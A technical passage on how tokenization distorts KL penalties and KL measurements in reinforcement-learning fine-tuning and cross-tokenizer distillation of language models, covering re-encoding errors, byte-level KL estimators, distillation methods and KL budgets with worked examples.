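If ba has probability 0.2 and bb has 0.1, a step with λ = 1 lowers their ratio from 2 to 1.81. In the fine model, this ratio depends only on the row after a first "b". The sampled string begins with "a", so the step does not change that row, and the ratio stays at 2 whatever the weights.

The two models can therefore agree only if λ = 0 in the coarse model, which leaves it unchanged. The fine model must then stay unchanged too, so its weights must also be zero. A nonzero weight on its first token would change the probability of starting with "a", and one on its second would change the probability of "b" after "a". So no useful training step gives the same result for both tokenizations.

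The proof requires ba and bb to have different probabilities. If they are equal, as when all four strings are equally likely, some nonzero steps agree. More importantly, the proof assumes that each tokenization has its own table with independent rows. In a neural network, the rows share weights, so a step on "ab" also affects what the model writes after "b", and the proof doesn't apply. The evidence for networks is experimental. Dong and Qin tried five objectives that weight tokens differently, and splitting tokens substantially changed the update under all of them.

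### What carries over to a KL penalty

None of the five objectives had a KL term, but the proof still covers the common sampled penalties. Subtracting k1 from the reward or putting k3 in the loss changes only λ. This holds for k3 because its gradient for a sampled token is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 − ρ/π. The proof doesn't cover a penalty that uses the exact KL between next-token distributions, because that penalty changes each score in a row by its own amount.

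The values of R don't carry over to training with a KL penalty inside the reward, because the penalty would give the two versions of a response different advantages. In these experiments, both versions had the same advantage. If the policy uses a non-canonical split ten times as often as the reference model, re-encoding removes about 2.3 nats from the log-ratio of a response that contains it. At β = 0.1, that raises the reward by 0.23, a considerable amount when a correct answer earns 1. At β = 0.005, it adds only about 0.01. A strong penalty could therefore make training more sensitive to re-encoding than Dong and Qin's results suggest, at least for the few responses affected.

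The audit's rates don't depend on the training objective, but they describe models before this kind of training. A penalty on re-encoded tokens no longer pulls the policy toward the reference model's tokenization, so non-canonical tokens could become more common during training.

### Reports of unstable training

Developers of training systems report more serious problems than the audit suggests. According to vLLM, re-encoding makes training unstable, and Hugging Face describes sudden spikes in the loss. *AT²PO* (2026) gives the most specific report, describing an attempt to reproduce an earlier method for training search agents. Runs with Qwen3 models often collapsed very early, but training stayed stable after a switch to storing token IDs.

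That switch removed the whole conversion to text and back, including any changes from tool parsing or formatting, so the comparison can't show that differences in tokenization alone caused the collapse. At the audit's highest rate, about eight of every 10,000 tokens an agent writes would change. Deleting a block of reasoning can remove thousands of tokens and change the context for everything after it, so it seems a more likely cause of sudden failure.

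Agents have other sources of instability. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that extreme log-ratios became more common after tool calls while the average KL stayed stable. It attributes this to tool results leading to situations where the reference model gives the policy's choices little probability. Its experiments were small and concern problems late in training, so they don't explain an early collapse.

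Re-encoding can also hurt training by splitting one task attempt into several samples, because a trainer that averages over samples then gives that attempt extra weight. In He and colleagues' coding runs, calculating both the advantages and the loss per attempt, rather than per sample, raised the best validation reward from 35.0% to 38.2%. Changing only the advantages lowered it to 33.1%.

The audit probably understates the problem for some runs. Its responses were in English and at most 200 tokens long, and the sampler excluded the least likely tokens, which together held up to 5% of the probability at each position. Unusual splits often use those tokens. Chatzi and colleagues found far higher rates of non-canonical responses to mathematics problems in German and Swahili. Text-preserving re-encoding is unlikely to destabilize training by itself when answers are short and in English. Nobody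 has measured its effect on long multilingual runs with a strong KL penalty, and storing the token IDs is easier than measuring it.

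## Comparing models that have different vocabularies

Storing the policy's token IDs doesn't help if the reference model has a different vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids this problem because the reference is a frozen copy of the policy. The problem arises when a developer shrinks or replaces the policy's tokenizer, or wants to keep the policy close to a model from another family.

Most of the relevant research is on distillation, which trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses and the teacher scores them, so the student corresponds to the policy and the teacher to the reference model.

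### What is still defined

If the policy's vocabulary contains [ab] and the reference model's doesn't, the reference model's probability for the sequence [ab] is undefined, and so is the ratio π(t)/ρ(t) in the KL formula. Matching tokens by ID number doesn't help, because the same number usually stands for different text in the two vocabularies. Pooling the vocabularies and giving each model zero probability for the tokens it lacks makes the divergence infinite whenever the policy can produce a token that only it has.

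Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* that the next-token KL needs a common vocabulary but, in theory, not a common tokenizer. The token-sequence KL would be defined for two models with the same tokens and different merge orders, but it could be very large because each model would rarely produce the sequences that the other learned from.

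The string KL doesn't require the models to share a vocabulary, because both models' tokens decode to bytes. Suppose the reference model has only the tokens a, b and c, and writes "ab" as [a, b] half the time and "c" the other half. The policy from the first example writes [ab] with probability 0.40, [a, b] with probability 0.30 and [c] with probability 0.30. The policy therefore writes "ab" 70% of the time and the reference writes it 50% of the time, so the string KL is still 0.082. The token-sequence KL is now undefined.

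### Deciding what counts as text

Before computing a string KL, a developer has to decide how to treat tokens that aren't text. For example, different model families end a response with different stop tokens. Suppose both models would stop at the same point with probability 0.9. If the developer treats the two stop tokens as the same event, stopping there adds nothing to the log-ratio. If the developer instead decodes the policy's stop token to its written name and scores those characters under the reference model, their probability might be one in a billion, which adds 20.6 nats.

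Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, warn that scoring the literal characters of stop tokens would train a student not to stop. They collect each model's stop tokens from its tokenizer, generation settings and chat template, and remove them from the text. They map all the teacher's stop tokens to the one the student used.

Other special tokens need a similar decision. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) describes training a Qwen3 student with a MiMo teacher. Their vocabularies share the first 151,665 entries, but Qwen3 has four more special tokens, which mark reasoning and tool results. The researchers sampled only from the shared entries and rescaled both models' probabilities over them. This gives a well-defined token-sequence KL between the two restricted models, but the student can no longer use its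 own reasoning markers.

Chat templates raise the same issue on the prompt side. Each model has its own conversation format, so Wang and colleagues put the conversation into the teacher's template before the teacher scores the response. The template is then part of the definition of ρ, so a different template would give a different KL. Singh and colleagues add that some tokenizers normalise Unicode characters irreversibly, so the two models may not be scoring the same bytes.

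### Scoring the same text with two tokenizers

The simplest method takes the text of a response, encodes it with each model's own tokenizer and subtracts the log-probabilities. Write s<sub>π</sub>(x) and s<sub>ρ</sub>(x) for the two models' canonical shares, each under its own tokenizer. As with a single tokenizer, each canonical probability is the string probability times the share, so

$$\log\frac{\pi(\mathrm{enc}_\pi(x))}{\rho(\mathrm{enc}_\rho(x))}=\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\rho(x)}+\log s_\pi(x)-\log s_\rho(x)$$

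The result is wrong by the difference between the two log canonical shares. In the example, the reference model has only one tokenization of "ab", so its canonical share is 1, while the policy's is 0.571. The average log-ratio is 0.082 + 0.70 × ln 0.571 = −0.309, which is unusable as an estimate of a divergence because a divergence can't be negative.

This error starts at zero when the reference is a copy of the policy, but it may not start at zero if the two models have different vocabularies. On transcribed speeches, for instance, the relative gap between string and canonical log-likelihood was several times as large for GPT-2 as for BLOOM.

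Some pipelines re-encode the text only for the reference model and keep the policy's sampled tokens. In *CAST* (2026), for example, the teacher's tokenizer encodes the decoded response, while the student's log-probabilities come from sampling. The average log-ratio is then

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{str}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[-\log s_\rho(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

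where H is the entropy of the policy's choice of tokenization for x. The reference model's uncounted tokenizations push the average up, and variety in the policy's tokenizations pushes it down. In the example it is −0.396.

If the policy can write each text in only one way, for instance because a mask restricts it to canonical tokens, H is zero in this formula. The average log-ratio then equals the string KL plus the average of −log s<sub>ρ</sub>(x), which is never negative. So for a masked policy, canonical scoring of the reference model gives an upper bound on the string KL, whatever the two vocabularies are.

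A lower bound on the string KL doesn't require log-probabilities. By the data processing inequality, the string KL is at least the KL between the two models' rates of any text property. For example, if 20% of the policy's responses switch language and 1% of the reference model's do, the string KL is at least 0.43 nats.

### A map of more than 1,000 models

The log-likelihood map described earlier is the largest comparison of models across vocabularies. Its variance-based estimate of the KL is

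$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log\pi(x)-\log\rho(x)\big]$$

When the log-ratio d = log[π(x)/ρ(x)] is small, the KL, which is the average of d over the policy's texts, is about half the variance of d. This is because the average of e<sup>−d</sup> over the same texts equals the sum of ρ(x), which is 1. For small d, e<sup>−d</sup> is about 1 − d + d²/2, so the average of d must be about half the average of d². The average of d² is nearly the variance, since the two differ only by the square of the KL, which is much smaller.

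If one model answers yes with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.50, the KL and half the variance are both 0.0050. The approximation fails when the models are far apart. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, the KL is 0.637, but half the variance is 2.64 if the scored answers come from the 0.50 model.

Some of the published distances look like cases of this. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* puts a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B 7 nats from the original, which is plausible. But it puts Google's CodeGemma 2B 1,655 nats from its nearest neighbor, a small DeepSeek coding model, on texts that average 972 bytes. A KL can't be larger than the second model's average loss on the first model's text, so the DeepSeek model would need a loss of at least 1.7 nats per byte on CodeGemma's output. Hayase and colleagues measured 0.986 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama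 3 model on short excerpts, so the 1,655-nat estimate is probably far too high. The mapping paper acknowledges that accuracy falls when a model doesn't match the distribution of the texts well.

The researchers checked the map's text-level distances on 287 models that share Llama 2's tokenizer. The true KL was too hard to compute, so they compared the distances with a substitute computed from token log-probabilities and found a correlation of 0.904. This result gives little evidence about pairs of models with different vocabularies. The map is good at sorting models into families, and it takes little compute because each model needs scoring only once (about ten minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU). However, its distances between families are not reliable enough to use for setting a penalty.

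### Rewriting the reference model's predictions

Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, express one model's predictions in another model's tokens. They ask how likely the reference model is to write a text whose encoding by the policy's tokenizer begins with given tokens. Suppose the reference writes single characters, and its text begins with "a" 60% of the time and with "ab" 50% of the time. If the policy's tokenizer merges a and b, the encoded text begins with [ab] 50% of the time. It begins with [a] only 10% of the time, because [a] appears only when the next character isn't "b". Using the reference model's probability for "a" directly would give [a] 60%.

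If the policy's vocabulary consists of the reference model's earliest merges, the conversion is exact and takes little compute. Each shorter token's probability is a sum over the longer tokens that begin with it. For two unrelated vocabularies, the exact method first converts to bytes and then adds the policy's merges one at a time. In the worst case, the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of merges. A beam-search approximation takes about half a second per token scored.

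An exact conversion would assign all of ρ(x) to the policy's canonical tokenization of x. If the policy produced only canonical tokenizations, the token-sequence KL from the converted reference would then equal the string KL. But Phan and colleagues assume that models never produce non-canonical sequences. Under that assumption, the converted score of a complete response is the reference model's canonical score, so the total is no more accurate than with the simplest method. The conversion also provides probabilities for tokens that the policy could have chosen but didn't, which the simplest method does not.

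### Matching one token at a time

Distillation needs those probabilities because a student learns more from a full distribution than from one number per response. Researchers have tried several ways to compare next-token distributions across vocabularies that take less compute.

Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), by Boizard and colleagues, sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compares them rank by rank. It works for any pair of vocabularies because it ignores which token each probability belongs to. If the teacher gives "yes" probability 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the student gives the reverse, the ULD loss is zero, although the KL is 0.339. ULD's results are erratic. In Phan and colleagues' test, it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B on school mathematics from 52.3% to 47.1%, while their own method raised it to 54.6%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ULD barely helped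 with one teacher but was the best of the existing methods with another.

Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) introduced GOLD, which aligns the two tokenizations of a response and merges the log-probabilities of tokens that cover the same text. GOLD can directly compare the two models' probabilities for tokens that are in both vocabularies, and it uses ULD's sorting for the rest. *CSD* (2026) notes that choosing between these modes requires manually checking each tokenizer pair, and instead compares the models over continuations that spell the same text.

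Restricting the comparison to shared tokens can hide a real difference. In the "ab"/"c" example, the shared tokens are a, b and c. After rescaling, both models assign equal probability to [a] and [c], so the KL at the first token is zero, although the string KL is 0.082. The restriction can also give a positive KL when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution over text. This happens if the policy writes [ab] half the time and [c] half the time. [c] is then the only shared token it ever starts with, so the KL at the first token is ln 2, or 0.693.

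Approximate likelihood matching (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) uses spans of text that start and end at a token boundary in both tokenizers. According to Wang and colleagues, its target for each span is a single likelihood, which doesn't specify which tokens the student should make more likely. If the spans cover the whole response, their log-ratios add up to the canonical log-ratio, which has the error derived above.

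The error can be larger for a single span, because a token boundary carries information about the text that follows. Phan and colleagues give the example of "111+11=12", which Llama 3 tokenizes with "12" as the last token. Llama 3 will almost never continue with "2", because it would have written "122" as a single token. A student that writes one digit at a time would therefore learn that "122" is wrong.

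Many newer methods spread span scores over the student's tokens. *CAST* divides each span's teacher score evenly and then regroups the tokens into sets of six, and *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) also assigns credit by chunks. *SimpleOPD* (2026) compares the models only at tokens that both tokenizers split the same way. Its objective is the token-sequence KL when the tokenizers are identical, but when they differ, the sum omits every mismatched token and is no longer a KL.

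Singh and colleagues (April 2026) compare the teacher's and student's byte predictions. They use Vieira and colleagues' beam search to convert the teacher's predictions to next-byte probabilities, and give the student a temporary extra output layer that predicts the bytes of its next token. Training minimises the KL between the two byte distributions along with ordinary prediction losses, and the developer then removes the extra layer. The method was competitive for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, though no method was best on every benchmark. The byte KL uses the temporary layer's predictions, so a low value doesn't establish that the student's own tokens give a similar distribution over text.

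### Byte-Prefix Marginalization

Wang and colleagues' method, from July 2026, keeps the student's ordinary output and rewrites the teacher's next-token distribution over the student's vocabulary. At a point where both tokenizers have a boundary, it works as follows:

1. For each teacher token, find the longest student token that its text begins with. This needs computing only once for each pair of tokenizers.
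2. Give the teacher token's probability to that student token, and add up whatever lands on the same one.
3. Put any probability that matches no student token into a separate residual category.
4. Train the student to match the result.

In an example from the paper, the student's vocabulary lacks "then" and "they":

| Teacher token | Probability | Student token |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.38 | the |
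| then | 0.22 | the |
| they | 0.12 | the |
| a | 0.10 | a |
| an | 0.08 | an |
| (others) | 0.10 | residual |

The target for "the" is 0.72. A method that keeps only shared tokens would discard 44% of the teacher's probability here and rescale the rest.

When the student is partway through a teacher token, the method keeps only the teacher tokens that begin with the text already written. Suppose the student writes digits separately, and the teacher gives "10" a probability of 0.3, "12" 0.1 and "1" 0.1, with no probability on other tokens that begin with "1". After the student writes "1", the method keeps these three tokens and divides their probabilities by their sum, 0.5. The target is then 0.6 for "0", 0.2 for "2" and 0.2 for the residual, which comes from the teacher's "1".

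A student token that spans several teacher tokens needs a correction. For example, the student has a single token for the marker that ends its reasoning, which one teacher writes in three pieces. Almost no teacher token begins with the whole marker, so the steps above would give the student's token a target probability near zero and teach the student never to finish reasoning. The correction multiplies the teacher's probabilities for the successive pieces. If these are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the target is 0.60. This is a lower bound on the teacher's probability of producing the marker, since the teacher could also produce it with other tokens. To keep the total at 1, the method subtracts the same amount from the student tokens to which the first mapping had assigned it.

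Wang and colleagues prove that the target is exact when no student token spans several teacher tokens, a condition that holds at more than 99% of training positions. The proof assumes that the student's tokenizer always picks the longest matching token, which byte-pair encoding doesn't always do. The target is also exact only for the teacher's next token. In the "ab"/"c" example, the reference model's [a] maps to the policy's [a], although the policy's encoder would turn the finished text "ab" into [ab]. The correction for spanning tokens applies only if the policy has just written [ab].

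The experiments used one student, Qwen3.5-2B, which averaged 24.7% on six mathematics and programming benchmarks before training. Each of three teachers trained it separately:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student, best existing method | Student, Byte-Prefix Marginalization | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4% | 35.3% | 39.0% | 33.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0% | 34.9% | 41.5% | 43.9% |
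| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4% | 32.8% | 38.7% | 34.4% |

The gains of 3.7, 6.6 and 5.9 points come from training with the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's distribution and was the best of three divergences. With the default, a symmetric mixture of the forward and reverse KL, the gains shrink to 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points. The reverse KL, the direction a KL penalty uses, still beat the existing methods with the first two teachers, but with MiniMax it reached only 28.5% before the run collapsed.

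Transferring the Qwen teacher's stopping decisions reduced the share of responses to a mathematics contest that hit the length limit from 97% to 34%.

The study also shows that teacher loss alone is a poor measure of closeness across vocabularies, because it can make a degenerate student look like a close match. With the GLM teacher, the rival method SimCT had the lowest teacher loss per byte on the student's own text because the student had fallen into repetition, which is easy to predict. A KL divergence subtracts the student's entropy from that loss, and repetition lowers both.

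### When matching the tokens broke the code

In early runs with the GLM teacher, the share of the student's programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9% late in training, while its performance in mathematics stayed stable. The programs were still syntactically valid, but 84% had whole blocks indented incorrectly, which changes what a Python program does.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to tokens containing only spaces or tabs. Tokenizers divide whitespace differently. Suppose a teacher encodes eight spaces as two four-space tokens, and the student has a single token for eight. The mapping assigns the teacher's probability for the four-space token to the student's four-space token. The teacher uses that token for half of an eight-space indent, but a student that has learned to use it for a complete indent will start writing code four spaces too early.

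Leaving these tokens out of the loss prevented the collapse, although they make up only about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code. Leaving out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, did not prevent it. ULD, GOLD and SimCT, which match the teacher's tokens less closely, had no comparable collapse on the same data.

The target here reflected the teacher's segmentation, and the student could follow it only by changing its text. A string KL wouldn't have this problem, because eight spaces are the same text however a model splits them. *Beyond Token Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness by training on the total probability of all student tokens that could complete a piece of text, so the student is free to divide that total among them.

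### More coverage can make training worse

In *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Hou, Jiang and colleagues asked whether the difficult positions are worth including. Across three teacher–student pairs, the vocabularies overlapped by only 39–65%, but 86–97% of the students' tokens matched exactly one teacher token. The pair with the smallest overlap had the most matches. At the matching positions, the shared tokens held about 99% or more of each model's probability.

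They trained with a reverse KL over shared tokens at matching positions, then added a loss for the remaining spans equal to the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Adding this loss made results worse by 0.27 to 1.20 percentage points in all 18 combinations of model pair and loss weight. Restricting the KL to the student's 16 most likely shared tokens kept at least 96% of the improvement and beat ULD, GOLD and SimCT on average for every model pair. The comparison did not include Byte-Prefix Marginalization.

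This is good evidence against that loss, but weaker evidence that the spans hold nothing useful. For a token the policy has just sampled, the gradient of the squared log-ratio is on average twice that of the KL, so the added loss isn't unreasonable in principle. But it relies on one sampled path through each span, whereas the loss at matching positions compares whole distributions, so noise could account for part of the damage. Hou and colleagues also found that the gradients from the spans were either opposed to those from the matching positions or nearly unrelated to them, and grew relative to them during training.

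### Which methods measure the string KL

| Method | Relation to the string KL |
|---|---|
| KL over next bytes, counting non-canonical tokenizations | Estimates it, with a small error from the beam |
| Canonical score for the reference, policy limited to one tokenization per text | Upper bound on average |
| Rates of any property of the text | Lower bound |
| Canonical scores for both models | Neither; can be negative |
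| Half the variance of log-likelihood differences | Neither; approximates it for similar models |
| ULD, GOLD, *SimpleOPD*, likelihood matching | Neither |
| Temporary byte layer (Singh and colleagues) | Neither; describes the layer |
| Byte-Prefix Marginalization | Neither; a close match at most positions |

The first method is the next-byte calculation from the section on estimating the string KL. It runs separately for each model and doesn't use the other model's vocabulary.

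### From distillation to a KL penalty

*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a KL penalty with a reference model that has a different vocabulary. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, solves it for the reward, and then fits the policy to pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends on how much larger the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses is under the policy than under the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 14B as the reference, comparing log-probabilities over spans of text that both tokenizers share.

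The Llama policy averaged 67.4% on six benchmarks with the Qwen model as its reference, 65.3% with the Llama model as its own reference, and 65.6% with ordinary DPO. The Qwen model was much stronger, at 75.7%, so the gain may come from training the policy towards a stronger model rather than from better regularisation. DPO uses a fixed set of responses, so this experiment doesn't test how a reference with a different vocabulary behaves when the policy generates its own text and is trained to maximise a reward.

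On-policy distillation does use the policy's own text, and the link to the penalty is exact when the vocabularies match. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that it is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let ρ be any reference model, τ the teacher, and the reward log[τ(t)/ρ(t)], with β = 1. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\tau(t)}{\rho(t)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\rho(t)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

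and the reference model cancels. The distillation results are therefore good evidence about the mechanics, such as how to line up tokens, what to do with stop tokens and which targets make training collapse.

Distillation results are much weaker evidence about whether a penalty would keep a policy close to its reference model. A distillation method succeeds if the student's test scores rise, and they can still rise when the target ignores a tenth of the tokens. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward pushes against the penalty, so the policy can drift wherever the penalty is missing. In Wang and colleagues' GLM pair, about 6% of the student's tokens were fragments of longer teacher tokens, most often digits. A penalty limited to one-to-one matches would leave those digits unpenalised, and in a mathematics run they include the answer that earns the reward.

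The KL starts at zero when the reference is a copy of the policy, so the penalty resists only the changes that training makes. With a reference from another model family, the KL may start at hundreds of nats on a long response, and the penalty pulls the policy toward that model's style and knowledge from the first step. A developer who wants only to limit drift should usually use a copy of the policy as the reference. If the tokenizer has to change, the developer can make the copy just after the policy has adapted to the new vocabulary.

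## Spending and comparing KL budgets

A developer who fine-tunes a model has to decide how large its KL from the reference may get, and this limit is the KL budget. Researchers also use KL to compare training methods, and they consider a method better if it achieves higher reward at the same KL.

### Ways to set a budget

The simplest approach is to fix β and accept whatever KL results. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summarization, with β = 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made the runs hard to compare.

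The same β can also lead to different KLs in different training code. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that putting the k3 estimate in the loss penalizes the KL with its arguments swapped, KL(ρ‖π), so training converges to a different policy. In the "ab"/"c" example with a reward of 1 for "ab" and β = 0.1, the best policy under the intended penalty is 0.69 nats from the reference, but training with k3 in the loss converges to a policy 0.50 nats away.

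For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues chose the KL in advance and let a controller adjust β after every batch:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 11 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so β needs about 35 updates to double. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

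According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β or to no penalty. Hugging Face's TRL library deleted its adaptive controller in a rewrite, and the Open Instruct library uses a fixed β of 0.05. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models that reason about images and text, still uses an explicit budget. It tracks a moving average of the KL and adjusts the penalty to keep that average within a limit.

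A developer can also train without a penalty, log the KL, and stop when it reaches a chosen value.

### Reward as a function of KL

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much real improvement a given KL brings. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

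The gold score rose at first and later fell, which is known as over-optimization. With d = √KL, two formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the formulas and depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats, and increasing n beyond that point lowers the gold score.

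Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. They note that some changes to a policy raise the KL without raising either reward. Splitting the same text into different tokens is one such change if the reward depends only on the text. Segmentation may have contributed to the gap, since reinforcement learning can cause this change but best-of-n can't. It probably wasn't the main cause, because the KL of their unpenalized reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

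In the same experiments, the gold score depended on the KL a run reached, not on its β. The penalty worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent over-optimization.

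How large should the budget be, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the number of preference comparisons, M, behind the reward model. In their theory, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the reference is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

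where K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from M arises because the comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. Beyond K ≈ ln(pM), a larger budget mostly gives the policy room to exploit the proxy's errors. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.69 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results don't determine the exact form. Either way, 500 times as much data justifies a budget only about 6.2 nats larger.

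If the reward depends only on the text, two tokenizations of the same text get the same reward, so their rewards can't be independent. The responses in this theory are therefore strings, and K is the string KL. If a run's token-sequence KL is 10 nats and 2 of those come from segmentation, K is 8 nats and the limit on the gain is 4.0σ rather than 4.5σ.

### The KL of best-of-n

Researchers usually compute the KL of best-of-n from a formula instead of measuring it:

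$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. It grows slowly with n, so Gao and colleagues needed n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had assumed gives the exact KL, is an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, like "ab" and "c" under the example reference model. The KL between the selected output's distribution and the reference can't exceed ln 2 = 0.693 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The same happens with pass/fail rewards. If the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time and ties are broken at random, best-of-16 has a KL of 1.18 nats, and the KL can't exceed ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats for any n.

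The formula is nearly exact when every response has a different reward and no single response is likely. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers scored by a reward model, but inaccurate for short answers or pass/fail tests.

Because best-of-n leaves the segmentation unchanged, its KL is the same over tokens as over text. Tokenization can still distort an estimate of it. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference model's probability of the winning response. In the "ab"/"c" example with n = 16, the estimator averages 0.69 with string probabilities, which is correct, and 0.74 with token-sequence probabilities. The second average is too high because a win by [a, b] looks like the selection of a very unlikely response.

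### How much of a budget is segmentation?

Suppose a fine-tuning run reports a KL of 10 nats for responses of 350 words. The reference model splits one word in 1,000 non-canonically and the policy splits six in 1,000, independently of the other words. Each word then adds

$$0.006\ln\tfrac{0.006}{0.001}+0.994\ln\tfrac{0.994}{0.999}=0.0058$$

to the segmentation term, which comes to 2.0 nats over the whole response. The text has moved by only 8 nats. A second run could also report 10 nats with no segmentation at all, and its text would have moved by the full 10.

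The reference model's rate here, which makes 30% of responses non-canonical, is realistic for some languages. Chatzi and colleagues measured about the same share for Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics in German. The policy's rate is hypothetical, since no published study has tracked how fine-tuning changes it. In theory, the KL of the best policy under a token-sequence penalty has no segmentation term, so segmentation is most likely to make up a large share of the KL in runs that only log the KL or that compute the penalty on re-encoded text.

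To measure the share, a developer can take a few hundred saved responses, subtract the string log-ratio (computed from next-byte probabilities) from the log-ratio of the sampled tokens, and average the differences. Using the same responses for both log-ratios removes most of the noise, because the contribution from the change in the text cancels. In the example, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 nats per response, so 400 responses give a standard error of 0.13 nats. At the speed Hayase and colleagues measured for a 1-billion-parameter model with a beam of 3, scoring 400 responses of 2,400 bytes under both models would take about four and a half hours.

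A quicker check is to re-encode saved responses from both models and count how many come back with different tokens. In the example, the share would be 30% for the reference model and 88% for the policy. This gap is a reason to do the full measurement but can't replace it, because a policy that uses rare words more often would show a similar rise even if it splits each word exactly as the reference model does.

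Segmentation also affects runs that use the measured KL to adjust β or decide when to stop. A controller with a target of 10 nats keeps the total KL at 10, so if segmentation contributes 2 nats, the controller raises β until the text contributes only 8. An early-stopping rule based on total KL ends the run sooner. On a plot of reward against KL, segmentation moves points to the right. If it made up a fifth of the KL throughout a run, a gold score that peaked when the text contributed 8 nats would appear to peak at 10.

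Re-encoding causes the opposite problem for a controller. In the first "ab"/"c" example, the canonical log-ratio averaged −0.295, which is below any possible target. The controller would lower β by 2% after every update, leaving it at 13% of its starting value after 100 updates.

### What a cap guarantees about the text

The string KL is never larger than the token-sequence KL, so a cap on the token-sequence KL also caps the string KL. Any guarantee that follows from a small string KL therefore still holds, though it may be looser than necessary.

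Pinsker's inequality is a common example. It limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event:

$$|\pi(A)-\rho(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)}$$

In the "ab"/"c" example, fine-tuning raised the probability of "ab" by 0.20. The string KL of 0.082 gives a limit of 0.203 on this increase, which is almost exact. The token-sequence KL of 0.786 gives a limit of 0.627, which is valid but about three times the actual increase.

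From 2 nats upward, Pinsker's limit is at least 1, so it provides no constraint. The data processing inequality remains useful for rare events at larger budgets. Suppose the reference model shows some harmful behavior in one response in a million. A policy 10 nats away could show it in at most 76% of responses. If only 8 of those nats are in the text, the limit is 63%. Both limits are too high for a budget of this size to rule out harmful behavior by itself.

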